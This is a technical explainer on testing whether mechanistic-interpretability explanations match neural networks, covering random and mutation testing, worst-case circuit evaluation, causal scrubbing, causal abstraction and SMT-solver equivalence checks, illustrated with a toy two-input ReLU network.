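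A smaller L makes the grid unnecessary. Subtracting the two formulas first gives a gap of 0.008 · ReLU(x − y), which changes by at most 0.016 per unit of distance. At the centre of the domain, (31.5, 31.5), a single test gives a gap of zero, and no point is further than 31.5 from the centre. This proves that the gap is at most 0.016 × 31.5 = 0.504 everywhere.

A tight L is hard to find for larger networks, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid with ten points per input has 100 points for two inputs, 10 billion for ten and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs.

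### How often random tests miss a broken network

Mutation testing breaks a program on purpose to measure what a test suite can detect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made 200 altered copies of each of four of their certified networks. In each copy, they changed one weight by setting it to zero, flipping its sign, or moving it up or down by 1. They used their exact checks to determine which copies still gave the right answer on every input, then tested each of the others on 20,000 random inputs.

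| Network | Broken copies | Missed by 20,000 random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | 186 | 0 |
| Day of the week | 172 | 1 |
| Routing table | 158 | 29 |
| Luhn checksum | 51 | 12 |
| Total | 567 | 42 (7.4%) |

The exact checks gave a definite answer for every copy. Random tests did well on the arithmetic unit and the calendar, where a changed weight tends to make many answers wrong. In the routing network, a weight may affect just one route, and a route that fixes 20 of the 32 address bits covers only 4,096 of the 4.3 billion addresses. A sample of 20,000 random addresses has about a 2% chance of including any of them. For Luhn, testing on a separate set of 40,000 numbers still missed 11 of the 51 broken copies.

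This is all consistent with the 3/n rule. If 20,000 draws turn up no failures, the rule limits the failure rate to 0.015%, which still allows about 640,000 misrouted addresses or 1.5 trillion misjudged card numbers.

### The worst inputs for three published circuits

Researchers usually judge circuits in language models by an average over sampled prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso instead looked at the prompts on which three well-known circuits match their models worst. The indirect-object circuit, in GPT-2, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2, completes the end year of an event that began in, say, 1732, where any two digits above 32 are correct. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function.

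To run a circuit alone, they replaced the activations outside it with those from a second prompt of the same type. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full network's, which is zero when the two are identical and has no upper limit. For each task they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts. Because the million combinations are not independent, they counted them as only 1,000 draws when calculating confidence. They also ran a milder version in which the replacement prompt had to share details with the original, such as the place and the object.

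| Circuit | Replacement prompt | Average | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | similar | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | similar | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | similar | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

When the model is nearly certain of a word, a divergence of 14.64 means the circuit gives that word a probability of about one in two million. The prompt that produced this figure is an ordinary one in which Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model's top answer is "Tiffany" and the circuit's is "them".

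According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, replacing the place and the object shouldn't matter, because the published account of the mechanism depends only on the names. A reader could still object that replacing unrelated details is unfair to the circuit, but this objection mostly doesn't apply to the milder version, where the circuit's largest divergence is still 15 standard deviations above the average. In one of the worst cases for that version, Jacob gives a necklace to someone, and the circuit answers "Jacob" where the model answers "Stephen".

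Many of the worst prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases used the same replacement prompt, which usually led the circuit to answer "file", a parameter that was not in the original function.

The greater-than circuit did best, but whether it matches the model depends on the matching relation. When any replacement prompt was allowed, the circuit and the model had the same top answer in the ten worst cases, even though the divergences were above 5. With similar replacement prompts, the largest divergence was 0.60, but for an event that began in 1520, the model's top answer was 30 and the circuit's was 21. Both are valid years, but they differ, so the circuit and the model are not top-1 equivalent on that input.

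### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed five statistical tests for evaluating circuits. Each starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that is rejected only if the data would be improbable if it were true. They tested the same three circuits, plus an "induction" circuit that continues repeated text and two circuits in transformers compiled from programs, where the right circuit is known in advance.

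| Test | Null hypothesis | Result for the four circuits from trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | circuit and model are about equally likely to score higher on a random input (40% to 60%) | all four fail |
| Independence | without the circuit, the rest of the model scores independently of the full model | only induction passes |
| Minimality | each connection matters more than 90% of randomly added ones | induction passes, indirect object and greater-than fail, docstring is unclear |
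| Sufficiency | the circuit is closer to the model than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | all four pass |
| Partial necessity | removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | all four pass against circuits from the rest of the model, docstring fails against circuits from the whole model |

In the first three tests, a circuit passes if the test does not reject the null hypothesis. Passing is weak evidence, because a test on a small sample may fail to reject a false hypothesis, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that was much better than the model on half the inputs and much worse on the other half would pass. Even so, the four circuits were far from passing. They outscored the model on 24% of inputs for indirect objects, 10% for docstrings,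 7% for greater-than and 3% for induction. The compiled circuits performed identically to their models.

To test independence, Shi and colleagues shuffled the scores many times to see how strong an association arises by chance. To test minimality, they added random paths to the circuit and judged whether a connection was unnecessary by comparing the effect of removing it with the effect of removing one from those paths. They could delete about half of the greater-than circuit's connections and a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's with little loss. The result for the docstring circuit is unclear because they report a pass in the main text, but report in an appendix that fewer than half of the connections stand out from the random ones.

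In the last two tests, by contrast, a circuit passes if the null hypothesis is rejected. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each comparison, and a circuit had to beat at least 96 of them. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits did this even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. The other two circuits did it when the random circuits contained 30%. With one method of replacing activations, removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, and Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone cannot establish a circuit's quality.

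The same circuits thus easily beat random circuits but fail to match the model. The two-input network shows how both can be true. A circuit that keeps only the connection carrying y agrees with the full network on 2,080 pairs. One that keeps only the ReLU unit agrees on 64 pairs, and one that keeps neither agrees on a single pair. The first circuit is far better than the other two but still wrong on 49% of the domain. *Dead Salmons* likewise recommends comparing each finding with the same analysis of a randomised network, but calls this a low bar.

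A stricter comparison can remove much of a circuit's advantage over a random set of components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits made of whole attention heads and layers for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing the task's circuit reduced accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. But it reduced accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuit for a different task, or 5.4 points more with another method of finding circuits. Most of the circuits' contents were useful for any task.

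Comparing circuits directly with the model can still lead to choosing the wrong one if the comparison relies on an average. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same discovery method. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the lower average KL divergence did worse on new prompts. For most tasks, performance on these prompts was measured by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model.

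### Moving a circuit to another version of the task

A confidence limit applies only to the distribution the sample was drawn from, and a small change in wording can put an input outside that distribution. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some changed the phrasing, some replaced names with letters, and others added more people or numbers. For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They then applied circuits found on one variant to variants that differed from it in a single respect.

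The score is 1 when the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 when it does no better than a model with every component replaced. A transfer fails if the imported circuit scores lower than the variant's own circuit by more than chance would explain. Repeatedly resampling the 200 test prompts gave an estimate of how much two scores for the same circuit could differ by chance. The median margin allowed for chance was 0.056.

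Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for seven. In one task, the prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks what one box contains. A circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for indirect objects in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Circuits for individual prompts fall into clusters that identify the right name in different ways.

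Using a broader mixture of prompts finds circuits that cover more cases, but it can hide differences between the mechanisms involved. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit found on a two-box version of that task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Almost all of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it scored well by combining two mechanisms. On another mixture, a circuit scored 1.25, so it favoured the right answer more strongly than the model did. The score compares averages, so an excess on some prompts can offset a shortfall on others, and even a score of exactly 1 doesn't show that the circuit matches the model on every prompt.

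### Searching where disagreement is likely

Unlike random sampling, a directed search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next input. It often follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input most quickly increases the gap between the network's output and the explanation's. The search has to use the unrounded gap, because rounded outputs are flat almost everywhere.

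In the two-input network, the gap is 0.008 · (x − y) when x is larger than y, so the gradient points towards larger x and smaller y. Starting from (40, 20) and moving one unit at a time, the search reaches (60, 0) after 20 steps and (63, 0) after three more, for a total of 23 steps compared with 12,270 random draws. But in about half of all pairs, x is at most y and the gap is flat at zero, so a search that starts there has no direction to follow. If the search is run from ten random starting points, all ten runs get stuck only about once in 900 attempts.

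That last figure depends on knowing the shape of the gap, which nobody knows for a network under test. For the network with an added spike at (a, b), the gap is zero and flat at every other whole-number pair, so following the gradient from those pairs never leads to the spike. A failed search therefore gives no probability that the explanation is right. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to the inputs the search tried, because it selected them by their gap and they don't represent the rest of the domain. If a search does find a disagreement, anyone can confirm it without statistics by running the network and the explanation on that input.

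Gradient search doesn't directly apply to words, because there is nothing halfway between "kiss" and "drink". One substitute is to rank sampled prompts by divergence, find what the worst ones have in common, such as romantic objects, and generate more like them. Another is to try synonyms. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for sparse networks, which researchers train to stand in for parts of a language model because their active features are easier to label. In one such network for GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym changed more than half of the 20 most active features in the worst-affected layer. Some of this change reflects GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of these replacements.

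Ladner and Althoff also searched for inputs on which the stand-in and the original computation differ most. The largest difference found is a lower limit on the true maximum, but an upper limit requires a proof. The gap between the two limits can matter in practice. Hadad and colleagues used a solver to check circuits that had passed sampled tests and found that many failed on nearby inputs the samples had missed.

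## Causal scrubbing: testing claims about internal steps

Suppose a researcher claims that the ReLU unit in the two-input network holds the excess of x over y. Comparing outputs cannot test this claim, even on all 4,096 pairs, because it does not examine the unit. The researcher can instead copy the unit's activation from a run on (40, 20) into a run on (30, 10). Both pairs have an excess of 20, so if the claim is true, the second run's output should not change. If it does change, the unit carries something other than the excess.

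Causal scrubbing makes many such swaps at the same time. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in 2022 in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*.

### A hypothesis in three parts

The researcher first writes the network as a graph, in which each node is a step of the computation and each edge carries a result from one step to the next. A node can be as large as several layers or as small as one unit, as long as the graph gives the same output as the network on every input in the dataset. The researcher then writes the explanation as a second graph, whose nodes compute things a person can name, such as "the excess of x over y". Finally, a correspondence pairs each node of the explanation with a node of the network. If one step of the explanation feeds another, the network must also have a connection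 between the paired nodes.

The correspondence records only which network nodes match which nodes in the explanation. It doesn't specify how an activation encodes a value, so an excess of 20 need not appear in the network as the number 20. Any network node without a match is unimportant under the hypothesis.

In one example from Chan and colleagues, a network reads three numbers, and its nodes A, B and C feed a node D. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second number, and D records whether at least one check succeeded. Under this hypothesis, node C and the third number are unimportant.

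### Swapping activations from the output backwards

The procedure starts at the network's output and works back towards its inputs:

1. Pick a random reference input from the dataset and begin at the output node.
2. For each important node that feeds the current one, pick a random input on which the paired step of the explanation has the same value as on the reference input.
3. Make that input the new reference for the node, and repeat from step 2 until you reach the network's inputs.
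4. For all the unimportant nodes that feed the current one, pick a single random input from the whole dataset and use their activations on it.
5. Compute the output from the substituted values.
6. Repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average result with the average for the unmodified network.

In the three-number example, suppose the reference input at D is (5, 6, 7). Node A can take its activation from a run on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. Node B needs a different input, because the second number is above 3 in the reference input but not in (8, 0, 4). Node C can use any input. A single run therefore combines values from many inputs, and if the hypothesis is right, the average result stays the same.

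Ordinary circuit tests replace only the activations outside the circuit. Causal scrubbing also replaces those inside it, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. If a node supposedly detects even numbers, its activation on one even number should be able to replace its activation on any other.

The result to compare is usually the loss, and Chan and colleagues convert it to a percentage:

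loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − shuffled loss) / (original loss − shuffled loss) × 100%

The shuffled loss comes from matching the network's outputs with the correct answers for other, random inputs. A hypothesis scores 100% if the swaps leave the average loss unchanged, and 0% if they raise it to the shuffled loss. The score can also be negative or exceed 100%, so Chan and colleagues treat it as an aid for comparing hypotheses, not as a true fraction.

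### Resampling, zero patching and mean patching

Before causal scrubbing, researchers mostly tested whether a component mattered by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Resampling instead uses the component's activation on another input, and the choice of replacement can make a large difference. Suppose someone wrongly claims that the ReLU unit in the two-input network is unimportant, and we test this on all 4,096 pairs.

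| Patching | Value given to the unit | Answers still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 50.8% |
| Mean | 10.66 | 1.3% |
| Resampling | its activation on a random pair | 26.3% on average |

All three replacements refute the claim, but the share of answers they make wrong ranges from half to nearly all. Zero causes the fewest errors because it is the unit's correct value whenever x is at most y. The mean, 10.66, causes the most because the unit never takes that value on whole-number inputs.

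Chan and colleagues prefer resampling because "this component doesn't matter" usually means that the component's activation carries no relevant information about the current input. It rarely means that the network ignores the activation altogether, since a huge number in its place would ruin almost any network's output. Substituting an activation from a random input tests the usual meaning, because the substitute has all the usual properties except a link to the current answer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also calls resampling probably the most principled choice, because every replacement is an activation that occurs naturally. It adds that mean patching inserts one average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many.

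Zero and mean patching can also mislead researchers about whether a component matters. Chan and colleagues describe a network in which a backup module takes over when the main module is inactive. Setting the main module to zero activates the backup, so the network performs almost as well as before and the main module looks useless. Resampling keeps the main module active but gives it the wrong information, so performance drops.

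### The parenthesis checker

Chan and colleagues first tried the method on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it passes two tests. The count test requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The horizon test requires that opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones when the string is read from right to left. The network is 99.99% accurate on random strings.

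Based on earlier work, the researchers believed that two of the network's attention heads (the "count heads") hold the result of the count test and a third (the "horizon head") holds the result of the horizon test. They tested this hypothesis and several refinements by causal scrubbing, using 2,000 reference inputs each time.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count heads hold the count test, horizon head holds the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
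| Count heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As in the 93% version, and count heads rely on a particular first-layer head | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| As in the 93% version, and horizon head checks each position separately | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| Position-by-position version with a corrected horizon test | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Combined account of the count heads and the horizon head | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
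| Shuffled outputs, for comparison | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The first refinement added a check to the hypothesis, because the count heads also reject strings such as ")(()", which have equal counts but start with a closing parenthesis. This cut the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. The original score of 88% did not reveal the omission. The two versions of the test agree on most strings, so a slightly wrong hypothesis can score nearly as well as a better one.

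The researchers corrected the horizon test after looking more closely at the first-layer head. They found that at each position it pays some attention to earlier positions, whereas they had assumed it measures the share of opening parentheses only from there to the end of the string. Allowing for this raised the score from 77% to 84%.

A hypothesis can also score well when the claim being tested contributes little to the score. The hypothesis that the count heads rely on a particular first-layer head recovered 88% of the loss. When the researchers replaced that head's output on these paths with its output on a random string, they still recovered 84%, so the claim about the head accounts for only four percentage points of the score.

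The combined account is the most detailed, and its 72% looks respectable. Its accuracy of 82% is less impressive, because shuffled outputs are already right 61% of the time. It closes only a little over half of the gap between shuffled outputs and the original network.

### Induction heads

The second study looked at induction heads, which continue repeated text. In a passage that mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", an induction head attends to the token after the earlier "urs" and predicts "ley". Like any attention head, it forms a query at the current position, compares it with a key at each earlier position, and copies a value from the positions that match best.

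Chan and colleagues studied a two-layer language model made only of attention heads. According to the standard account, the query depends on the current token, the value depends on the token at the matching position, and the key comes from a first-layer head that passes on the previous token. Scrubbing these claims one at a time recovered 51% of the loss for the query, 90% for the value and 79% for the key. Scrubbing all three together recovered only 35%.

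The researchers then looked for the information that the swaps had destroyed.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads also keep their actual attention when forming queries and keys | 91% |
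| 76% version, but in forming queries, three heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
| 86% version, with special cases for the previous-token head, such as quotation marks | 89% |

Three of the four heads in the 91% version attend to earlier copies of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, they attend to every previous "Democratic" in the text. Averaging a head's attention over many texts hides this pattern because the copies appear in different places each time. The 91% version avoids the problem by leaving the heads unchanged, so it doesn't explain what they do. The 86% version explains that copies of the same token give a first-layer head the same information, so attending only to the current one would work equally well. Chan and colleagues accepted a score a few points lower in exchange for this more specific claim.

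These percentages cannot be compared with those for the parenthesis checker. Here 0% means the induction heads received unrelated text while the rest of the model ran normally, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The whole scale therefore covers a loss difference of 0.053.

### The two-input network passes in full

For the two-input network, the hypothesis matches the ReLU unit to the excess of x over y, and the output to the larger number. The 4,096 input pairs fall into 64 groups according to their excess, and a swap can use any two pairs from the same group. There are 4,411,744 ways to choose a reference pair and a pair to copy from, including choosing the same pair for both. The unit's activation is the same throughout each group, so none of these swaps changes the output.

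No other pair has an excess of 63, so the unit can only receive its own activation back. The explanation therefore recovers 100% of the loss, even though it gives 63 for the pair (63, 0) and the network outputs 62.

The result would be the same if the network's weight were 0.5 instead of 0.992. Such a network would return the midpoint of x and y whenever x was larger, which is far from the maximum on most of those pairs. The score would also stay the same if someone claimed that the unit holds the square of the excess, because the groups would not change. Causal scrubbing tests which inputs the network treats alike at each step, but not whether the network computes the values given in the explanation.

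The method detects a wrong grouping. Suppose we hypothesize that the unit records only whether x is larger than y. The pair (40, 20) could then receive the unit's activation from (10, 3), and the network would output 27 instead of 40. Over all permitted swaps, accuracy would fall from 99.98% to about 52%.

### False hypotheses that pass

An average can hide errors that cancel. Take a network that should add three digits and a fourth number, which is either 1 or −1, but always gives an answer 2 too high. For 4, 9, 6 and 1, it outputs 22 instead of 20. Someone proposes that the network ignores the fourth number, which is false. Scrubbing this hypothesis replaces the fourth number at random:

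- In half of the runs, it stays the same, and the error is still 2.
- In a quarter, 1 becomes −1, which lowers the output by 2 and removes the error.
- In a quarter, −1 becomes 1, which raises the output by 2 and makes the error 4.

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Looking at inputs separately shows that the hypothesis is false, because the average error falls to 1 on inputs that end in 1 and rises to 3 on those that end in −1. Comparing the scrubbed outputs directly with the original ones also shows this, since they differ by 2 in half of the runs.

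Chan and colleagues nevertheless chose the average loss. They argue that some of a network's behaviour is noise, and that an explanation would have to account for this noise if they compared individual outputs. Their choice is reasonable if the aim is to explain why a network does well on average. But individual outputs, including the noise, matter to someone who wants to replace the network with its explanation.

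Direct comparison still misses effects that cancel within a single input. In another of their examples, an induction head adds 10 to the score of an answer, an inhibiting head subtracts 3, and other components add 3. A hypothesis that mentions only the induction head predicts the correct total of 10. One remedy is to look for the worst permitted swap instead of swapping at random. The hypothesis treats the inhibiting head and the other components as unimportant, so replacing either one alone should not change the score. Removing only the inhibiting head's contribution raises the total to 13, which reveals the omission.

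Chan and colleagues propose an adversary who can add restrictions to a hypothesis to change its score. The parenthesis study shows why one might be useful. The researchers split the horizon head's input at each position into parts and drew the parts from different strings. This made the hypothesis more specific, yet its score rose from 77% to 84%, because mixing the parts diluted signals that the hypothesis had overlooked. An adversary could require all the parts to come from the same string, which would bring the score back to 77%. The proposal is incomplete, because the adversary may want to rewrite the network as an equivalent graph that is incompatible with the original one. A search for the worst swap can also fail to find it.

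A hypothesis can even introduce knowledge that the network lacks. Chan and colleagues imagine a network that must give the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that the network cannot compute. It guesses on easy questions and answers "I don't know" on hard ones, where mistakes are heavily penalized. The false hypothesis is that the network answers hard questions correctly. Scrubbing then replaces half of the hard questions with easy ones on which the network happened to guess the required bit. Under their scoring rules, the average score rises from 0.25 to about 2.6, because the correct answers determined which swaps were allowed.

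Other hypotheses pass because they leave out too much detail. In the parenthesis study, a hypothesis with a single node, in which the whole network computes whether the string is balanced, recovers 100% of the loss. This hypothesis is true but doesn't describe the steps in between. Looking at individual inputs or searching for bad swaps doesn't help, because there is no error to find. The researcher has to divide the explanation into smaller steps.

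Splitting explanations into smaller steps can distinguish some that always give the same outputs. Quicksort and mergesort produce different intermediate lists, so a hypothesis that names quicksort's lists should fail on a network that uses mergesort. In other cases, smaller steps don't help. Suppose a network compares two positive numbers a and b by checking whether 1/a is less than 1/b, but the explanation says it checks whether a is greater than b. The explanation passes even if it has separate nodes for a and b, because two inputs with the same a also have the same 1/a. The two checks differ only outside the domain of positive numbers. For a = −1 and b = 1, the network outputs yes and the explanation gives no.

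### What a score supports

If a hypothesis is exactly right, no permitted swap can change the average result, so a drop too large to be sampling error is evidence against the hypothesis on that dataset. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. The horizon head classifies a string as unbalanced if it detects a failure at any one of up to 40 positions, so a small mistake in the hypothesis about each position can cause a large drop.

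Passing the test supports only the claim that the network's average performance on the dataset survived a random selection of the permitted swaps. It doesn't limit how much the explanation and the network can disagree on any particular input, so it doesn't certify that they match on every input. Chan and colleagues say that causal scrubbing cannot verify explanations the way a proof checker verifies mathematical proofs. They suspect that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation.

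### Changing the explanation along with the network

The theory of causal abstraction sets a stricter standard. It uses one map to translate the network's activations into the explanation's values and another to match changes in the network with changes in the explanation. The explanation is an exact abstraction if, for every matching pair of changes,

translated state of the changed network = state of the changed explanation

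The usual change is an interchange intervention, which runs the network on a base input but replaces some activations with those from a source input. The researcher makes the same replacement in the explanation and compares the results. Geiger and colleagues note that causal scrubbing instead uses the explanation only to choose which inputs to swap, without intervening on it.

For the two-input network, this extra step is enough to find the error. With (20, 30) as the base and (63, 0) as the source, the explanation adds the source's excess of 63 to the base's y of 30 and predicts 93. The network computes 30 + 62.496, which rounds to 92. This source produces a difference of 1 with every base, and no other source causes a disagreement. There are 64 values of y and 64 of the excess, so 4,096 combinations cover every intervention of this kind.

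Geiger and colleagues give a larger example in which the check is also exhaustive. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They wrote a network by hand that computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Take a base input whose first pair matches and whose second pair doesn't, so the answer is "false". If the activations for the second pair come from a source input whose second pair matches, both the network and the algorithm change to "true". With three shapes, there are 81 inputs and 531,441 ways to choose a base input and a source input for each of its pairs. They confirmed in code that the network and the algorithm agree on every permitted intervention.

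For trained networks, researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interventions after which the network and the explanation give the same output. If the source is always the same as the base, this is ordinary agreement on outputs. In the two-input network, the accuracy is 4,095/4,096 when all bases and sources are equally likely. This is again an average, and it depends on which interventions the tester samples.

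### Recent evidence on swap tests

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate a circuit. Another test removes a circuit instead of swapping its activations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained with most of their weights at zero, which makes their circuits easier to read. Removing one of these circuits severely worsens the whole model's loss. This shows that the model depends on the circuit, but not what information the circuit's activations carry.

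Many explanations of individual activations show that a unit is active exactly when a concept is present, but don't explain how strongly it is active. The claim that the strength is irrelevant also needs a test. In the same work, the researchers therefore forced each activation to one of two values and measured how much the loss increased.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measured how much the score depends on which swaps are chosen. Asiaee trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and built simplified versions that kept up to 256 of the 512 units in one layer. He then swapped the retained units' values between images, in both the original and the simplified network, and counted how often the two networks' answers agreed.

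| How the 256 units were chosen | Agreement, each unit swapped with probability 0.1 | Agreement, probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Most variable activations | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| At random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With the milder swaps, both versions pass a 90% threshold with statistical confidence, including the one with randomly chosen units. With the stronger swaps, none of the simplified networks passes. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report how they drew the swaps.

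Asiaee also provides confidence limits that remain valid when a researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The limits also hold if the researcher draws some swaps more often because they look likely to fail. Each of those swaps counts for correspondingly less, so the estimate still refers to the original mixture of swaps. This targeted sampling is slower when failures are rare. For the version with the most variable units, it took 131 runs to establish 90% agreement, compared with 64 for ordinary sampling.

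Better statistics don't identify which mechanism the network uses. Asiaee tested circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 by copying their activations from a normal prompt into a run on a corrupted one. A three-head circuit restored 96.4% of the model's preference for the right name, and a 13-head circuit restored 97.2%. Both results exceed the 90% threshold with statistical confidence, although the two circuits explain differently how the model does the task.

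## Solvers that search a continuous domain for a counterexample

No test can visit every pair of real numbers, but a solver can reason about all of them together. It does this by looking for the opposite of what we hope to prove:

1. Give the network and the explanation the same input variables.
2. Write the domain, the network and the explanation as constraints on those variables.
3. Add a constraint that the two outputs disagree.
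4. Ask the solver for values that satisfy all the constraints at once.

If the solver finds an input on which the explanation and the network don't match, that input is a counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, it returns "unsatisfiable", and the two match on the whole domain. If it runs out of time or memory, whether they match remains unknown.

### Writing the query

Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, wrote such queries for pairs of networks, and an explanation can take the place of one of them. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. The weighted sums in a network are already linear equations. A ReLU with input z and output h becomes a choice between two cases:

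(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)

The disagreement constraint depends on the matching relation. If outputs must differ by less than a tolerance ε, the query asks for an input where some output differs by ε or more. For the same top answer, suppose the network gives two answers the scores a₁ and a₂, and the explanation gives them b₁ and b₂. They disagree when

(a₁ ≥ a₂ and b₂ > b₁) or (a₂ > a₁ and b₁ ≥ b₂)

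The query uses both ≥ and > so that ties go to the first answer. With ten possible answers, the network and the explanation can disagree in 90 ways, and the query lists them all.

For the two-input network on real numbers from 0 to 63, the query asks for x and y where the unrounded output and max(x, y) differ by at least 0.5. The solver has two cases to consider:

- If x is at most y, the gap is zero, so this case has no solution.
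- If x is above y, the gap is 0.008 · (x − y), which reaches 0.5 when x − y is at least 62.5. The pair (62.75, 0) is one solution.

Different solvers may return different solutions. If we require x and y to be whole numbers, the only solution is (63, 0). If x and y are real numbers from 0 to 62, x − y cannot exceed 62, so neither case has a solution and the query is unsatisfiable. This proves that the gap is below 0.5 for every real pair in the smaller square.

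### Why the general problem is hard

Once the solver has chosen a case for every ReLU, the remaining constraints are linear, and standard methods solve them quickly. But each ReLU doubles the number of combinations. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance have 300 ReLUs each, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but not always enough to finish in a reasonable time.

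Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any search problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known method is fast on all such problems. Teuber and colleagues credit the result to the 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues that introduced the solver Reluplex, and to a 2021 paper by Sälzer and Lange.

The check is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle's variables are 1 for true and 0 for false, and its conditions look like "a or b or not c". The term ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. For each variable v, the term v − ReLU(2v − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so it penalizes values that are neither true nor false. Let V be the sum of all these terms. A network that outputs ReLU(1 − V) reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast, always reliable check of the explanation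 "the output is always below 1" would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind.

Comparing two networks is no easier. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks always have the same top answer is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for proving that no solution exists. Earlier work had shown the same for deciding whether two networks' outputs always agree within a tolerance.

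### Early experiments with an SMT solver

Eleftheriadis and colleagues ran the general-purpose solver Z3 on a laptop with a limit of ten minutes per query. In one experiment, networks classified ten-bit inputs by whether they contained three or more 1s in a row. Each query compared a network with one hidden layer to a network with two.

| Units in the first network | Units in the second | Do all outputs differ by less than 10? | Is the top answer always the same? |
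|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 + 5 | proved in 48 s | counterexample in 0.2 s |
| 20 | 10 + 10 | proved in 157 s | counterexample in 0.4 s |
| 35 | 15 + 15 | proved in 531 s | proved in 182 s |
| 50 | 20 + 20 | no answer | counterexample in 86 s |
| 100 | 30 + 30 | no answer | counterexample in 240 s |
| 150 | 40 + 40 | no answer | counterexample in 450 s |
| 200 | 50 + 50 | no answer | no answer |
| 300 | 60 + 60 | no answer | no answer |

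Ten bits have only 1,024 possible values, so testing them all would have settled every row almost immediately. The experiment is still useful for measuring how the solver's work increases as the network grows.

Proofs took much longer than counterexamples. For networks that classify images of handwritten digits, Z3 found a disagreement within two minutes in nearly every query, even with 200 units per layer. To get a proof, the researchers compared a ten-unit network with a copy that differed in one of its 7,960 weights and biases. Z3 proved in 30 seconds that the outputs stayed within the tolerance, but it could not determine whether the top answer stayed the same. When they changed two weights, it could not determine either.

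### Computing ranges instead of trying every case

Bound propagation avoids splitting into cases by computing, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each value. If x and y lie between 0 and 62, then x − y lies between −62 and 62, the ReLU unit between 0 and 62, and the output between 0 and 62 + 0.992 × 62 = 123.504. This range is correct but far too wide, since the output never exceeds 62. To reach 123.504, y and x − y would both have to be 62, which would make x 124.

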